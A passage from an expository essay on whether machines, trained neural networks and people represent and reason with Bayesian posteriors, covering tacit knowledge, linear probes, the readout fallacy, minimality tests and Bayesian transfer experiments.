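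Wright accepts that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he doubts that it favours the theory with axioms for words. One could keep the list of 100 sentences and add that a single brain state helps to cause the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing *a*. This would explain the same patterns without assuming that the speaker knows what *a* means. Similarly, an engineer could describe the counting machine's registers and its fraction, and predict the effect of every fault, without mentioning a posterior. Evans's test can therefore find a common cause without showing what that cause represents. It can distinguish a rule over counts from a list of forecasts, but someone who denies that the counts represent a posterior can accept that result.

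Evans did not think tacit knowledge amounted to belief. In his example, a rat that has fallen ill after eating a certain food is left in a state that only makes it avoid that food, though we may casually say the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person with that belief might warn her family, leave the food out for an enemy, or take a little each day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believed and wanted. Tacit knowledge of what *a* means is more like the rat's state, since it serves only to produce an understanding of sentences. The counting machine's tallies are equally limited, because they serve only to produce forecasts.

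The test is hard to apply to neural networks, where a fault in one connection may shift thousands of outputs slightly. This differs from both the table machine's isolated errors and the complete change that follows a fault in the fraction. Davies thought that descriptions in terms of tacit knowledge were only approximately true of networks, and denied that networks could acquire such knowledge. Budding argues that large language models can acquire it by Davies's own definition, because some features of their architecture provide the structure and systematic causes he required. But an architecture that allows common causes does not guarantee one for any particular posterior. To find out whether a network has one for the coin, researchers would have to alter its internal state after one order of flips and check whether the effects match those of the same change after other orders.

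### The chess program and its queen

Some systems have dispositions that they do not encode. Dennett tells of a programmer who criticised a rival's chess program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

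Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes two ways a chess program could come to bring its queen out too early. The program might consider its weakest pieces first and turn to stronger ones only if it found no good move. If its scoring also rewarded aggression, it would reach the queen too soon, because aggressive moves are hard to make with weak pieces in the opening. Alternatively, its tactics for controlling the centre might be so poor that good opponents could force the queen out to protect the knights. In that case, Cummins remarks, early deployment is the opponent's goal.

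The pea plants that seem to weigh risks may be a natural example of such a disposition, if their preference for steady or variable soil comes only from the shape of their growth curve. *Knowledge of Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Complicated equations correctly describe her movements, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance.

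A third possibility is that the chess program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins argues that even this would not give the program a belief about its queen. It would execute the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch". By contrast, the program does represent the position of the pieces, because it records the position during play and uses that record in later steps. Cummins counts a state as knowledge or belief only if it can serve as a premise in reasoning and be corrected by evidence.

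Evans's test would distinguish the instruction from the other two cases. Deleting the instruction would stop the early queen moves and leave the rest of the program's play much as it was. Without such an instruction, one could stop those moves only by changing the scoring or the tactics, which would also affect many other moves. So the test can detect a rule that a system executes, even though Cummins would not call that rule knowledge.

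The counting machine represents the flips, in that it updates and uses the two counts, but it only executes its prior, which is built into the 1 and the 2 in its fraction. Suppose the machine instead kept separate tallies of heads and tails, started each at 1, and forecast heads by dividing the heads tally by the total. After seven heads and three tails it would store 8 and 4, the two parameters of the posterior, and its forecasts would be the same as before. The prior would now be in the memory, but nobody could separate it from the data, because a Beta(5, 2) prior followed by three heads and two tails would also leave 8 and 4. It would be odd if moving two additions from the program to the memory gave the machine a posterior it had lacked before. The stored numbers together with the procedure that uses them are a better candidate for what encodes the posterior.

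## If a posterior can be read out of a network, does the network represent it?

Someone designed the counting machine, so we know which numbers it stores and how it uses them. Nobody designs what a trained network stores or how it uses it, so researchers have to look for both in its internal activity. Their usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity out of that activity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites Alain and Bengio (2017), who applied simple classifiers to networks' intermediate layers, as an early and influential example.

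### How a probe works

A linear probe multiplies the activity of each unit by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. Suppose the record machine has stored ten flips, with 1 for a head and 0 for a tail. The posterior mean is (s + 1)/12, where s is the number of heads, so a probe that gives every flip a weight of 1/12 and adds 1/12 recovers it exactly. The probability that the coin favours heads isn't a linear function of the flips, so recovering it exactly takes a more flexible probe, such as a small neural network.

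Researchers usually test a probe on inputs it was not fitted on, in case it has only memorised its examples. They may also shuffle the target values among the inputs and fit the probe again. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) explains that success on new inputs does not by itself rule out a probe flexible enough to fit any target. Such a probe should also do well with shuffled targets.

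Passing both checks shows that the quantity can be decoded, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activity can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

### Belief states in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known positive result in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a small transformer to predict symbols from Mess3, the hidden Markov model with three hidden states, and computed the exact belief state for every possible input sequence. These belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The network's activity at each position consisted of 64 numbers. They used ordinary linear regression to map these numbers to points in the triangle, and the resulting points closely reproduced the fractal.

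The pattern emerged gradually during training. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, which is the best guess when the activity carries no information about the target.

But Mess3 can't show that a network encodes more than its next-symbol forecast. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mess3's belief states and next-symbol forecasts are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe that recovers one can recover the other.

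Shai and colleagues' other main process avoids this problem. It generates two random bits, then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and repeats. Suppose an observer knows that a group of three has just begun. If the first bit is 0, the next two will be 00 or 11. If it is 1, they will be 01 or 10. In both cases the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the forecasts are the same, but the belief states differ and will lead to different forecasts one step later. An observer who starts in the middle also has to work out where the groups begin, which gives 36 possible belief states.

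A linear map could not recover these belief states well from any single layer of the transformer, but it could from the activity of all the layers together. Shai and colleagues then compared the distances between the decoded points with the distances between the true belief states, which gave an R² of 0.95, and with the distances between next-symbol forecasts, which gave only 0.31. The regression was fitted to make the points match the belief states, so the 0.95 mostly confirms that the map works. The 0.31 is more informative, because it shows that the network's forecasts alone could not have produced the map.

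This is stronger evidence than matching outputs. A system can forecast perfectly at one step while discarding differences that matter only later, and those forecasts would not show the loss. Shai and colleagues suggest that training preserves such differences because they eventually affect a later forecast, though they note that the argument is less direct for transformers than for recurrent networks. Someone has built a transformer, choosing its weights by hand, that predicts this process perfectly without a linear map of belief states. Good prediction therefore does not guarantee the linear map, which is a finding about what training produces.

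Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network performs anything like a Bayesian update. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) partly addresses this question by proposing an algorithm for how attention carries out a restricted form of belief updating.

Later work extended the decoding to more complicated processes. *Transformers learn factored representations* combined the symbols of five independent processes into a single symbol. A joint belief state for all five takes 242 numbers, while five separate ones take ten. After training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a linear probe recovered beliefs about two processes that influence each other, with an R² of at least 0.992. Riechers and colleagues also built on this method in their quantum and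 post-quantum results.

### Comparing how states change

A probe compares states one at a time, but inference also involves moving from one state to the next. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) had already compared both the states and the transitions, using the idea of simulation from computer science. Machine A simulates machine B if each state of B can be translated into a state of A that gives the same output, and if translating a state and then adding an observation gives the same result as adding the observation and then translating.

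The counting machine simulates the record machine in this sense, because counting the heads in a list and then adding a new head gives the same counts as adding the head to the list and then counting. The record machine doesn't simulate the counting machine, because two heads in three flips could come from any of three lists.

Mikulik and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four that involved choosing between two sources of uncertain reward. They then trained other networks to translate between the recurrent networks' states and those of exact Bayesian machines. The Bayesian machines simulated the trained networks very well, but in the other direction the outputs were sometimes clearly wrong. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks kept distinctions the Bayesian machines drop, such as the difference between heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads.

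The same one-way relation holds between the record and counting machines, which makes the result harder to interpret. Any system that remembers its whole input can be translated into a Bayesian one, provided the translation does the counting. In the reward tasks, even the states of untrained networks translated well into Bayesian states. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large untrained network gives almost every input history its own internal state and so records the input without learning anything.

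### The readout fallacy

A full record of the input is always a sufficient statistic, so a strong enough probe can compute the posterior from the record machine's list of flips and get a perfect score before the machine has calculated anything. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, use the term "readout fallacy" for concluding from such a score that the system itself performs Bayesian computation. *Excess Separability* (2026) credits Pimentel and colleagues and Voita and Titov with the general point that an expressive enough probe can recover any property computable from the input.

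The usual checks don't detect when a probe has learned to calculate posteriors from raw data instead of reading out ones the network already represents. Such a probe will do well on new inputs. It will also fail when the posteriors are shuffled, as a probe that only reads them out should, because the shuffled values no longer depend on the input.

Using a linear probe helps because it limits how much the probe itself can compute. In the process with two random bits, no linear probe can compute the third bit from the first two, and its best prediction is always 1/2, which gives an R² of 0. But an untrained network can supply the nonlinear step that the probe lacks. A single unit that is active only when both bits are 1 is enough, because the third bit equals the sum of the first two minus twice that unit's activity. A wide layer with random connections may well contain units that a probe can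 combine to the same effect.

Researchers can check for this by running the same probe on an untrained network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) did so with small transformers and four-state hidden Markov models. Every trained network came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the exact Bayesian loss. The table gives the average divergence of the decoded belief states from the exact ones, so lower is better.

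| How clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

The probe's R² on the trained networks was between 0.78 and 0.93, which would look like good evidence of learned beliefs without the other two columns. Recent symbols nearly determine the belief state in these processes, so a probe can decode it well even if the network has learned little. An R² is therefore weak evidence without a baseline. This doesn't undermine Shai and colleagues' result, because their decoding improved greatly during training.

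A probe's success on a trained network can also be misleading. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while he pushed its activity in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. From one token to the next, the active direction usually stayed the same and otherwise moved to a neighbour on the ring. He then trained a small transformer on the text, and a linear probe recovered the exact posterior over the active direction with an R² of 0.49. But the R² was still 0.41 for a transformer trained on text where the direction could jump to any of the other seven, although that network could not have learned the ring. Only the difference of 0.08 is evidence that the first network's internal state reflected the rule by which the direction moved. Consistent with this, the two networks' scores did not differ in passages before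 the first change of direction, where the rule has no effect.

### Does the network use what the probe finds?

If a network uses the posterior that a probe recovers, altering its activity to encode a different posterior should change its output to match. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the Mess3 transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained. The map that decoded the belief states best was almost useless for changing the network's forecasts.

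The reason lies in how regression chooses its weights. We can divide a network's activity into directions that vary independently of one another. Ordinary regression gives each direction the weight

(covariance with the target) / (variance of the direction).

Suppose one direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another has a variance of 10^-8 and a covariance of 10^-6. The first gets a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 100, even though the second barely varies. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which in effect adds a constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.01, the first weight stays at about 0.1 and the second falls to 0.0001.

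Emneby and colleagues compared both methods with a direct search for directions that control the output.

| How they found the directions | Error in the decoded beliefs | Error in the forecast after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ridge regression decoded the beliefs less accurately than ordinary regression, but intervening along its directions changed the forecasts almost exactly as a new belief should. The network's output therefore depends on something close to what Shai and colleagues decoded, though not on the directions that ordinary regression finds. However, forecasts and belief states are interchangeable in Mess3, and the intervention came just before the output, so what it changed could be only a forecast.

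Balcells and colleagues tested six open-weight language models that had never been trained on the processes used in the study. They gave each language model 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden Markov models and fitted linear probes once its forecasts had settled. The R² at the best layer ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the language models' activity contained information about beliefs that next-letter forecasts could not explain.

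Balcells and colleagues then changed the activity at the last ten positions to encode the beliefs that a different history would have produced. The models' forecasts shifted towards those that fitted the inserted beliefs, especially when the changes were made in the last third of the layers. Inserting an unrelated belief did not have this effect. When they intervened in early layers, later layers sometimes restored information about the original forecast.

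The inserted belief still implies a forecast for the next letter, and that forecast might account for the whole effect. Balcells and colleagues therefore also changed beliefs while holding the forecast fixed. They could decode the change in later layers, but they leave open whether it influences the model's predictions beyond the current position. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that an intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it computes.

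### Moving part of a network to a new task

Another way to test what information a network has kept is to reuse part of it in a task that needs more information than the original one. Orhan and Ma (2017) did this in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, using networks that estimated a quantity from two noisy cues. Each cue was the activity of 50 simulated neurons, and its reliability varied from trial to trial. The networks were trained to minimize squared error, and their only feedback was the true value after each trial. This training required them to learn the posterior mean, but not to preserve the posterior's width for any later step.

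Orhan and Ma then froze the hidden layer of a trained network and connected it to a larger network that also received a third cue. Combining all three cues optimally requires the width of the posterior from the first two. Suppose the first two cues together give an estimate of 50 and the third gives 56 with a variance of 2. The best combined estimate is 52 if the first estimate has a variance of 1, but 54 if it has a variance of 4. The larger network received the first two cues only through the frozen layer, and it still performed almost optimally.

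Information about the width had clearly survived in the hidden layer. Orhan and Ma also identified how the layer carried it in tasks where scaling all the input activity up or down leaves the best answer unchanged. When the input was more reliable, fewer hidden units were active, but the active ones responded more strongly. They concluded that the networks implicitly represent uncertainty. But they also expected such information to survive often, since even a few random combinations of the input can retain most of its information.

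Kalburge and Lengyel base an objection on that observation. If the frozen layer is replaced with a "copycat" that simply passes its inputs through, the larger network receives all three cues in raw form and can learn to combine them. The copycat therefore passes the test without having done any inference. Passing shows only that a module has preserved the information needed to compute the posterior, not that it has computed it.

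### The demand for minimality

To exclude copycats, Kalburge and Lengyel require a representation to be minimal as well as sufficient. If X is the input, r the activity and z the unknown quantity, the ideal activity minimises

I(X; r), subject to I(z; X | r) ≤ α.

I(X; r) is the information the activity carries about the input. I(z; X | r) is the information the input adds about the unknown quantity once the activity is known, and α is a small tolerance. For ten flips of a coin with a uniform prior, the record machine's list carries about 8.4 bits of information about the flips. The number of heads carries about 3.5 bits, and the remaining 4.9 bits add nothing about the bias.

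These quantities are hard to estimate in neural networks, so Kalburge and Lengyel used probes instead. They used one flexible probe to try to recover the posterior from the hidden layer, and another to try to recover the input. If the network's representation is minimal, the first probe should do well and the second badly. For comparison, they also built a copycat and a network whose hidden layer encoded the exact posterior.

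They trained networks on three tasks, including Orhan and Ma's cue combination and coordinate transformation. In coordinate transformation, the network adds two uncertain quantities. For example, it adds the direction of the eyes to an object's position relative to the eyes to find the object's position relative to the head. An estimate of 30 degrees can come from 10 plus 20 or from 20 plus 10, so a minimal representation would not keep the two parts separately.

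The third task, Kalman filtering, is to track a changing quantity from a series of noisy measurements. At each step, the Kalman filter predicts the new value, then combines its prediction with the latest measurement using the same formula that combined touch and sight in Ernst and Banks's experiment. For example, if the prediction is 2 with a variance of 0.75 and the measurement is 4, the new estimate is 3.5 when the noise variance is 0.25 and 2.75 when it is 1.25. The noise level differed between trials, and the networks had to infer it from the measurements.

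In the first two tasks, the probe could recover the posterior fairly well, but the input could also be recovered about as well as from the copycat network. The networks had rearranged their input to suit the task but kept the information the task didn't need. In Kalman filtering, recurrent networks with 13 hidden units lost some information about past measurements, but much less than an exact filter would. The probe also recovered the posterior less well from them than from either comparison network, and its performance fell as training continued. Cutting the hidden layer to five units didn't produce a minimal code either. Kalburge and Lengyel conclude that training for good performance does not generally lead to probabilistic representations.

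In one case, a network compressed its input but discarded information needed for the posterior. Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks on only the two lowest levels of reliability and tested them on higher ones. The cue-combination network kept the posterior at first, but with more training it came to resemble an estimator that gets the mean right but always assumes the same width. An earlier conference version, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), reports that some networks compressed their input early in training on coordinate transformation, then lost the compressed code as the posterior became easier to decode.

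Kalburge and Lengyel used small networks and chose simple tasks because the exact posterior is known for them, leaving transformers for later work. Training didn't reward the networks for discarding information, and those in the first two tasks had 200 hidden units for 100 inputs, so it isn't surprising that they kept so much. The failure of the five-unit networks is harder to explain this way.

### Is minimality the right test?

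The record machine fails the demand for minimality because it stores the order of the flips. But suppose it had a program that, on request, calculated the posterior from the list and chose the best action for any loss. It would be odd to deny that this machine reasons about the coin when asked, just because it keeps a full record of the flips. The record would also let it restart its count from the sixth flip if it were later told that the coin had been swapped after the fifth, which the counting machine could not do.

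Kalburge and Lengyel partly answer this by applying the demand to particular circuits, not to whole systems. The light-sensitive cells in the eye preserve much of the input, but a later brain area can still have a minimal representation. Similarly, the record machine's list is not minimal, but the two counts it calculates for each forecast are. So if one part of a system fails the test, a posterior may still appear in another part. In the networks for the first two tasks, it had nowhere else to appear, because the hidden layer led directly to a single output unit. A transformer has many layers, each of which can use the whole input, so testing one layer would tell us much less about the whole network.

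They also distinguish strong from weak representation. A strong representation irreversibly discards everything irrelevant to the posterior, while a weak one may keep the rest of the input as long as a linear readout can isolate the posterior. In cue combination, a linear probe could recover the posterior from the trained network, but also from the copycat. In coordinate transformation, the trained network's code was more linear than the copycat's, but the gap between linear and flexible probes did not differ significantly from the gap in untrained networks. In Kalman filtering, they found little evidence of even a weak representation.

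The weak standard may be too easy to meet, as the copycat's success in cue combination suggests. The record machine also meets it. After ten flips, adding up the list gives the number of heads. This sum is a linear readout that ignores the order of the flips and determines the whole posterior. The list therefore passes the weak standard, though it fails the strong one and the machine has not yet processed it.

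Minimality also depends on the choice of posterior. The probability that the coin favours heads is 0.5 both before any flips and after five heads in ten. A memory that was minimal for this posterior would merge the two cases. But one more head should raise the probability to 0.75 in the first case and only to 0.61 in the second, so a machine with that memory could not update correctly. The counting machine can update correctly because it stores more than the current probability requires. The Kalman networks may have retained some of their past measurements for a similar reason, since their task required evidence about the noise as well as about the quantity they were tracking.

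Even a minimal memory can be hard to use. Suppose we replaced each pair of counts in the counting machine with an arbitrary code number and gave the machine a table for moving from one code to the next. It would discard exactly as much information as before, but no simple calculation on the code would give a probability.

The transformer trained on five processes at once comes closer to minimality than Kalburge and Lengyel's networks seem to, since about ten dimensions held 95% of the variation in its activity. But each process's belief states in that experiment correspond one-to-one to forecasts, so the ten dimensions could contain five forecasts instead of five posteriors. The other 5% could also contain a good deal of the input. Emneby and colleagues found that a probe can decode beliefs very accurately from directions with almost no variance, and a probe might be able to decode the input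 from such directions too.

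## What separates storing a sufficient statistic from reasoning with it?

We can see what the counting machine contains without using a probe. After seven heads in ten flips, it stores 7 and 10, which determine the whole posterior if the prior was uniform.

1. How probable is it that the coin favours heads? The answer is about 0.887.
2. What is the chance that the next two flips both land heads? It is 8/12 × 9/13, or about 0.462.
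3. What would the forecast be for someone who had started with a Beta(10, 10) prior, a curve bunched around a fair coin? It would be (7 + 10)/(10 + 20) = 17/30, or about 0.567.

Anyone who has the two counts and knows a little statistics can work out all three answers. The counting machine can't give any of them, because its only output is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.667 whatever we ask.

A state can therefore determine an answer that the system cannot produce. A state determines the answer to a question if some function maps the state to the answer, but the system can use the state to answer the question only if it has a procedure that computes this function on request. If the counts are a sufficient statistic, the functions exist, but the system may not have procedures for computing them.

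The procedures the counting machine lacks may be small. To calculate the chance that the next two flips are both heads, it would only have to copy its counts, add an imaginary head to the copy, forecast again and multiply the two forecasts. It already does most of this arithmetic, but it can't apply it to a flip that hasn't happened. Evans's test for tacit knowledge doesn't detect that limitation, because the machine's forecasts would have a common cause even if it could never do anything but forecast the next flip.

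### Five operations

Reasoning with a posterior takes at least five operations, and the coin provides an example of each.

The first is updating on new kinds of evidence. Suppose a witness who misreports one flip in five says that an eleventh flip landed heads. If the coin's bias is θ, the probability of this report is 0.8θ + 0.2(1 − θ), or 0.2 + 0.6θ. The forecast should rise from 0.667 to 0.684, whereas a head that the machine observed itself would raise it to 0.692. The counting machine can only add a whole head or ignore the report, and both are wrong. Fractional counts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the new posterior isn't a Beta curve, so no pair of counts describes it exactly. The grid machine only has to multiply each weight by 0.2 + 0.6θ instead of θ.

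The Beta(10, 10) question requires changing the prior. The counting machine needs 10 and 20 in its fraction instead of 1 and 2. The grid machine's weights already include its old prior, but because that prior was flat, multiplying each weight by θ^9 × (1 − θ)^9 and rescaling gives the new posterior.

The same posterior can lead to different decisions when the payoffs change. After seven heads in ten flips, a bet that wins £1 if the coin is biased towards heads and loses £5 otherwise gains about 32p on average. If the penalty is £10, the bet loses about 25p on average and is better declined.

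Another operation is marginalisation, which means averaging out variables that are not themselves of interest. Someone forecasting only the next flip, for example, has to average over every bias the coin might have. The grid machine does this at every flip. The counting machine uses the result Laplace got by doing it once in the eighteenth century.

Finally, a reasoner can decide whether to seek more data. The bet is not worth taking after ten flips with the £10 penalty, but an eleventh flip might change that. If it lands heads, the probability that the coin favours heads rises to 0.927, and the bet is worth about 20p. If it lands tails, the probability falls to 0.806, and declining is still right. Since heads has a 2/3 chance, seeing one more flip before deciding is worth about 13p. To calculate this, a system has to work out how it would update on each possible outcome and apply the costs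 to each result.

The table shows what each machine would need for each operation.

| Operation | Table machine | Record and counting machines | Grid machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update on an unreliable report | New entries for every history that includes one | A new formula, and for the counting machine more memory | A new multiplier |
| Change the prior | A new number in every entry | Two new numbers in the fraction | One rescaling of the weights |
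| Change the costs | Another list | A new formula for each type of decision | A step that averages the costs over the weights |
| Average out the bias | Already in the entries | Already in the formula | Nothing, since it does this at every flip |
| Decide whether to flip again | Another list | A program that tries out imagined flips, and the costs | The same |

As built, no machine performs all five operations, and only the grid machine performs any of them itself. It is also the easiest to extend, because an engineer can replace its prior (the starting weights), its likelihood (the multipliers) or the quantity it forecasts (which enters only at the final step) without changing the other two. The counting machine combines all three in its fraction.

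### Learning the parts separately

Behavioral experiments can test for such separate parts. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) thought near-optimal performance was too weak a criterion and proposed testing for what researchers now call Bayesian transfer. People learn a prior in one task and costs or a likelihood in another, then face a new combination. Someone who stores the parts separately should do well at once, while someone who has learned a separate response table for each combination will need feedback first. With three priors, three likelihoods and three sets of costs, a Bayesian has nine components to learn, and a table learner has 27 tables.

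Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, review several experiments of this type. In one, Trommershäuser and colleagues asked people to touch a small green circle on a screen within 700 milliseconds, which is too fast for anyone to control exactly where the finger lands. After several hundred practice trials, the experimenters added a penalty for touching a red circle that overlapped the green one. A hit on green earned 2.5 cents, and a hit on red could cost 12.5.

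The best place to aim now depends on how much a person's finger strays. Suppose that aiming at the centre of the green circle hits green 90% of the time and red 20% of the time, while aiming further from the red circle lowers these figures to 80% and 4%. The first aim loses a quarter of a cent per trial on average, and the second earns 1.5 cents. In the experiment, people's average aim was close to the best one in all six arrangements of the circles, and they showed no sign of gradual improvement over the first trials with penalties. They had apparently learned their own variability during practice and could combine it with the new penalties.

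Other experiments study how long people wait for more data. Battaglia and Schrater asked people to touch a hidden target while dots appeared around it one by one. Waiting made the target's position clearer but left less time to move accurately. People balanced the two nearly optimally, and waited longer when the dots were more scattered.

The successes have limits. When Wu and colleagues used two penalty regions with different penalties, people systematically misaimed. In another task, people had to touch two targets in turn within a time limit, and they gave slightly more time to the first even when the second was worth five times as much. Maloney and Zhang also cite Janetos and Cole (1981), who described two tasks in which animals performed almost optimally but a very simple rule would have done about as well. A person who simply aims further from the penalty region when the penalty is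 higher might also look Bayesian over a narrow enough range of penalties.

### How much do people transfer?

Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, tested transfer to a noisier cue. Twenty-six people completed 1,500 trials of looking for a hidden octopus, using eight dots scattered around its position. A white octopus and a black one tended to appear in different areas, and the position of one varied more than that of the other. The best estimate weighs the average position of the dots against the prior, by the same formula that combined touch and sight. In the last two of five blocks, some trials had dots with twice the largest spread used until then. For the octopus whose position varied more, the optimal weight on these dots was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for the familiar ones. People's weights did not fall significantly. The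 experimenters told a second group of twelve that one octopus moved around more. This group gave the noisier dots less weight, but still far more than was optimal.

Such results are hard to interpret, because someone can recombine a prior and a likelihood correctly while misjudging both. Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, devised a measure that separates errors in recombining them from errors in judging them. Participants used five splashes to locate a coin thrown into a pond. There were two throwers, one more than three times as accurate as the other, and the splashes were either close together or widely scattered. Each participant first learned two of the four combinations, for example the accurate thrower with close splashes and the inaccurate one with scattered splashes. They then faced a new pairing of a familiar thrower with familiar splashes, and no longer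 saw where the coin had landed.

Lin and colleagues used each person's behaviour in the learning phase to estimate the prior and likelihood the person assumed. From these they predicted how much the person's weight on the splashes should change for the new pairing. The transfer score is the actual change divided by the predicted change. If the weight should rise from 0.6 to 0.9 but rises only to 0.75, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 is ideal, and 0 means no transfer.

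Among 96 people, those who had learned the two combinations in separate blocks scored 0.59 on average, and those who had learned them mixed together scored 0.46. The difference was not significant. A replication with 159 people gave medians of 0.52 and 0.50. Scores varied widely, so an average or median near 0.5 does not mean that everyone made half the required change.

In a second experiment, the new splashes had a spread that participants had never seen. When this spread fell between two familiar ones, the median score was 0.85, which did not differ significantly from ideal. When it fell beyond them, the median was only 0.35. Repeating the experiment gave 0.84 and 0.40, respectively.

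Gradual learning can't explain this transfer, because performance on the new pairings did not improve from the first ten trials to the last ten. A Bayesian model also fitted better than a learned linear rule or a model that weighs remembered examples. But people did worse outside the familiar range, whereas someone with a full model of the throwers and the splashes should have done equally well there. Lin and colleagues suggest that people had learned a direct mapping from what they saw to an approximate posterior, which works only near the cases they trained on. This resembles amortised inference in a neural network.

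Another kind of experiment does the reverse of a transfer test by changing the prior and the costs while keeping the best responses the same. For example, an experimenter could secretly switch from even prior odds and unequal losses to 2-to-1 odds and equal losses, as with the two guessers described earlier. Someone who tracks the prior and the costs separately would have to relearn both and should do worse for a while, whereas someone who has learned only which response to give would not need to change anything. *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (Sohn and Jazayeri, 2021) used pairs of this sort and found evidence of a Bayesian strategy in a task about timing intervals, but not in one about correcting for a rotated view of one's own movements. People may therefore reason with a prior in one task and follow a learned rule in another.

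### Uncertainty or darkness?

Transfer tests measure behaviour, but locating a posterior inside a system requires showing that some internal state represents uncertainty. A state that seems to represent uncertainty may instead represent something that causes it, a problem Lippl and colleagues call representational indeterminacy. For example, a pedestrian who distrusts her estimate of a car's speed at night may be representing how uncertain she is, or she may have learned to discount such estimates in the dark. Researchers could decode a posterior over speed from her brain in either case.

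Even when outside conditions are held constant, brain activity that carries information about uncertainty may reflect something else. Walker and colleagues (2020) studied trials in which an image's contrast never changed, and found that activity in a monkey's visual cortex still contained information about how uncertain the monkey was. But the monkey's own estimate of the contrast could have varied from trial to trial, and the activity might have reflected that estimate.

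Lippl and colleagues therefore require source invariance. If light rain on a dark night makes the car's speed as uncertain as heavy rain in daylight does, a state that represents the uncertainty should be the same in both conditions, whereas a state that represents darkness will differ. The state should also be specific to one quantity, so that uncertainty about the car's speed can be distinguished from uncertainty about its distance or from general uncertainty.

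As with rain and darkness, different kinds of evidence about the coin can lead to almost the same posterior. After five heads in ten flips, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.139. After 34 reports from the witness who is wrong one time in five, half of them heads, it is 0.137. The grid machine ends up with almost the same weights in both cases, so an engineer who saw only the weights could hardly tell which evidence had produced them. A counting machine that treated the reports as flips would store 17 heads in 34 flips, and its posterior would have a standard deviation of only 0.082. The number of flips is a good guide to uncertainty while all the evidence comes from flips, so it takes the reports to show that this machine only counts observations.

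The neural evidence is incomplete. Hénaff and colleagues reported in 2020 that the variability of individual neurons in a monkey's visual cortex reflected several sources of uncertainty, as source invariance requires. But as Lippl and colleagues note, the study had no behavioural results, so it could not show whether or how the animal used this information. The behavioural evidence from humans is mixed. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* describes studies that compared gambles stated in numbers with equivalent gambles on hitting a target. One study found that people weighed probabilities differently in the two cases, and another found broadly similar performance. The numbers and the targets also looked different on the screen, so any difference in behaviour may not have been due to the source of the uncertainty.

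A strict requirement of source invariance would penalise some good reasoners. If the witness turns out to have been lying throughout, a system that kept the source of each piece of evidence can discard the reports, while the grid machine can't separate them from the flips in its weights. The record machine raised the same difficulty for the demand for minimality. Lippl and colleagues avoid much of it by treating source invariance as a matter of degree. A group of neurons can keep some information about darkness and still represent uncertainty, provided the uncertainty is easier to read out.

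### Generalising to new levels of uncertainty

Source invariance shows that a state represents uncertainty, but the system might still use that uncertainty according to a rule of thumb. On a single task, researchers can always find a prior and a likelihood that make the rule look Bayesian. Lippl and colleagues accept this, so they use the model fitted to the first task to make a prediction about a second, a test they call probabilistic transfer. Researchers fit a generative model to someone's behaviour in one task, then teach the person a new task under low uncertainty. They then raise the uncertainty, without further feedback, and check whether the person's answers change as the laws of probability require.

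Suppose a driver learns in clear weather that a car's braking distance is the square of its speed, in suitable units. A car doing 20 needs 400 to stop. In fog, her estimate of the speed is still 20, but with a standard deviation of 5. The average braking distance is now

20² + 5² = 425,

because the extra distance needed at higher speeds outweighs the distance saved at lower ones. If she also gets the right answer at other levels of uncertainty, and for functions other than the square, it becomes hard to see what else she could be doing but averaging over a distribution. Someone who merely adds a margin for fog has no reason to add 25.

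The other computation Lippl and colleagues recommend is a change of variables. Suppose a quantity x has a Gaussian posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and a person has to name the most probable value of e^x. The answer is 2.12, whereas it would be e, or 2.72, if x were known to be exactly 1. Equal ranges of x correspond to wider ranges of e^x as x grows, which spreads the probability more thinly at the high end and moves the peak to a lower value.

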